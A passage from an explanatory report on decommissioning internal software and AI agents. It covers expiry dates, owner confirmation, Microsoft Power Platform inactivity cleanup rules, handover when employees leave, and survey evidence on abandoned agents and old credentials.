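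Someone also needs time to do the work. Google's *Large-Scale Changes* recommends assigning the work of moving users off an old system to a team with an interest in removing it. In Google's experience, moves left to each user are unlikely to finish, partly because engineers copy existing code when writing something new. At the mail-order company, the analyst's former colleagues get little benefit from cancelling an old key, whereas central IT must deal with the consequences if someone steals it.

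### Expiry dates and owners' confirmation

An expiry date makes inaction safer because the software's permission to run ends unless someone renews it. Microsoft (2026) told customers in May that they can set an expiry date for an agent's access to other systems when they add the agent to Agent 365.

Shorter permissions create more renewal work. If 500 tools each need renewal every 90 days, their owners have to make about 2,000 decisions a year, or eight every working day. A company could limit the 90-day term to tools that can move money and give low-risk tools a year.

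Expiry can also cause a failure that nobody notices. The refund tracker's job skips records with errors. If it treated a rejected key as another such error, the page would keep showing an old list of refunds, and customer service could chase refunds that the company had already paid. When access expires, the page should show a clear notice or stop opening. The owner and a deputy should both receive warnings beforehand, since one may be on vacation.

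Periodic confirmation requires a person to say that the software is still needed. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an independent tracker of changes to Microsoft's documentation, describes preview policies that require this confirmation for agents and can take action if nobody gives it. In May, Microsoft's staff said these reviews were still manual, with more automation planned.

Owners may confirm without checking, because clicking "yes" is much faster than finding out. Microsoft's low-code Power Platform makes this particularly easy. When an environment is about to be disabled for lack of use, an administrator can prevent the cleanup by pressing a button labeled "Trigger environment activity", which itself counts as activity. Microsoft's *Automatic deletion of Power Platform environments* does not mention any need to give a reason.

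No one knows how often owners confirm their tools carelessly. A better form would list last month's users and the date the tool's key was last active, then ask the owner what those users would do without the tool. For the refund tracker, "finance would have no monthly total" is a useful answer. If nobody answers, the tool should be suspended rather than approved for another year.

A decision to disable an agent should be easy to reverse. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, the sponsor who decides whether an agent is still needed can disable it but needs an owner or administrator to turn it back on. This protects against someone restarting an unsafe agent, but it may make a cautious sponsor reluctant to suspend one.

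### Inactivity rules and year-end tools

Inactivity rules don't require an answer from anyone. They disable or delete software after a period without use. On Microsoft's Power Platform, the period depends on the type of environment, the separate area where people build apps and workflows:

| Environment | What happens without activity |
|---|---|
| Developer environment | Disabled after 30 days and deleted 15 days later |
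| Developer environment under Microsoft's extra management features | Disabled after 60 days and deleted 15 days later |
| Dataverse for Teams, used for apps within Microsoft Teams | Disabled after 90 days and deleted 30 days later |
| Default environment without workflows | Deleted after 120 days |
| Default environment with workflows | Deleted after 402 days |

Administrators have seven days to recover a deleted environment. For an ordinary developer environment, that period ends 52 days after the last activity, so an employee who takes two months of parental leave could return to find the environment permanently deleted. Administrators and the environment's creator receive email warnings, but the creator may not read them during the leave.

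Microsoft chose 402 days to protect annual and seasonal workflows, but a year-end app with no workflow doesn't get that protection. If people last used the default environment on December 31, Microsoft could delete that environment around April 30, eight months before they need the app again. Organizations with premium licenses are exempt from this rule for default environments. In April 2026, according to a notice republished by the IT company itelio, Microsoft extended inactivity cleanup to sandbox environments, which companies often use for testing, and set a 60-day limit.

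The rule can also miss abandoned software. Power Platform measures activity for a whole environment, so one popular app can protect dozens that nobody opens. It also counts scheduled workflows as activity, so if the refund tracker's nightly job ran there, the environment would look active for years after everyone had stopped using the page. Google avoids a similar mistake by ignoring test runs.

Counting only visits from people could make a tool look unused when the company still needs it. A workflow that warns staff when a freezer fails may go months without a visit or an alert, but the company would still want it to work when the freezer failed. The register should record when each tool is next likely to be needed and what event would trigger it, so that an administrator can exempt it from retirement.

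Individual Power Automate workflows have had their own inactivity limit. *Can anyone tell me what's the limitation on a free Microsoft power automate account?*, an older forum post, quotes a Microsoft rule for free and some other plans. Microsoft emailed the creator of any workflow that had not started successfully for 90 days, then turned the workflow off 30 days later if the creator did nothing. Some paid plans had no such limit, so an annual workflow's survival could depend on its license rather than its importance.

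A short wait before suspension and a long one before deletion would limit both kinds of damage. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* describes a Microsoft preview policy for agent identities that warns owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables the identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. The 365 days between disabling and deletion cover a full annual cycle, so a year-end agent might fail when finance first tried to use it, but someone could still restore it. A failure on the accounting deadline would still be disruptive, so finance should test the agent a few weeks earlier.

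Keeping rarely used software isn't always worthwhile. Meta argues that when a feature serves an event that happens once every few years, building something new for the next event is usually better than maintaining unused code. An agent makes rebuilding cheaper, provided a company still has the old tool's description and test cases.

### When an employee leaves

When an employee is leaving, the company should review what she built before her last day. The analyst could have explained the three-day rule, transferred the hosting account and told central IT about the key in half an hour. After June, the company had to reconstruct all of this from logs and other people's memories.

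A departing employee's software is easier to list when it runs on a central platform. Microsoft's *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization* explains how administrators can list all workflows that one employee created, find those with no remaining owner and add a new co-owner. Before the departed employee's account closes, the new co-owner should test any workflow that signs in through it.

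Microsoft offers automated tasks for when an agent's sponsor leaves, which notify the sponsor's manager and co-sponsors and transfer responsibility to the manager. Its guidance is unclear about what happens without these tasks. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that responsibility then transfers silently. But the consultancy Simform interprets the operational documentation to mean that an administrator has to set up the transfer and that the departing employee's record has to name a manager. A company that relies on the transfer should test it with a dummy account.

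Even a successful transfer may leave software without a real owner. A manager who inherits 30 agents in one day may know nothing about any of them, even though the register lists an owner for each. The company could give her 30 days to keep, reassign or suspend each one. Automatically shutting everything down on the departing employee's last day would remove unwanted access sooner, but it would break tools that colleagues need. High-risk keys may justify that disruption, especially if the employee is leaving after a dispute.

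### Evidence on abandoned agents and old credentials

The most direct recent figures come from Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), which presents a survey that a security company paid for. It reports that 21% of organizations have a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19% are highly confident that they fully retire them. More organizations review agents' permissions (68%) and clearly document what their agents are for (59%).

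The alliance, a nonprofit that promotes cloud security, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Token Security paid for the survey and helped write the questions, and the alliance's researchers analyzed the answers. Token Security sells tools for discovering and controlling agents, so it benefits if the results alarm potential customers.

The survey asked people about their organizations' practices, and its published findings don't count abandoned agents or working credentials. An organization without a formal process may still cancel every key, and one with a process may neglect it, as the General Services Administration did with its retired robots. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) says that many agents keep their permissions long after their intended use, but gives no figure. The survey found that 82% of organizations had discovered at least one unknown agent during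 the previous year. The alliance's press release says that 82% have unknown agents running, but some may have since registered or removed the ones they found.

Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions* (2026) reports that 68% of surveyed organizations can't clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. Aembit, which sells access controls for software and agents, commissioned the survey. If an agent and an employee share an account, a recent sign-in doesn't show whether the agent is still working, so central IT may keep the agent's access for fear of interrupting the employee.

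Measurements of actual credentials would be more useful than opinions. Datadog's figures on old AWS keys come from customers' systems, but Datadog sells security monitoring, and an old key may belong to software that people still use. The government auditors who found leftover access to retired robots had no product to sell and knew the robots were out of use. However, they examined only one agency, and its robots weren't AI agents.

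A company can run a similar check by picking 20 tools that its register lists as retired and having someone who did not retire them check whether the tools' keys still work, their jobs still run and their data still exists. If even three of the 20 have a working key, the company should recheck the rest of its retired tools.
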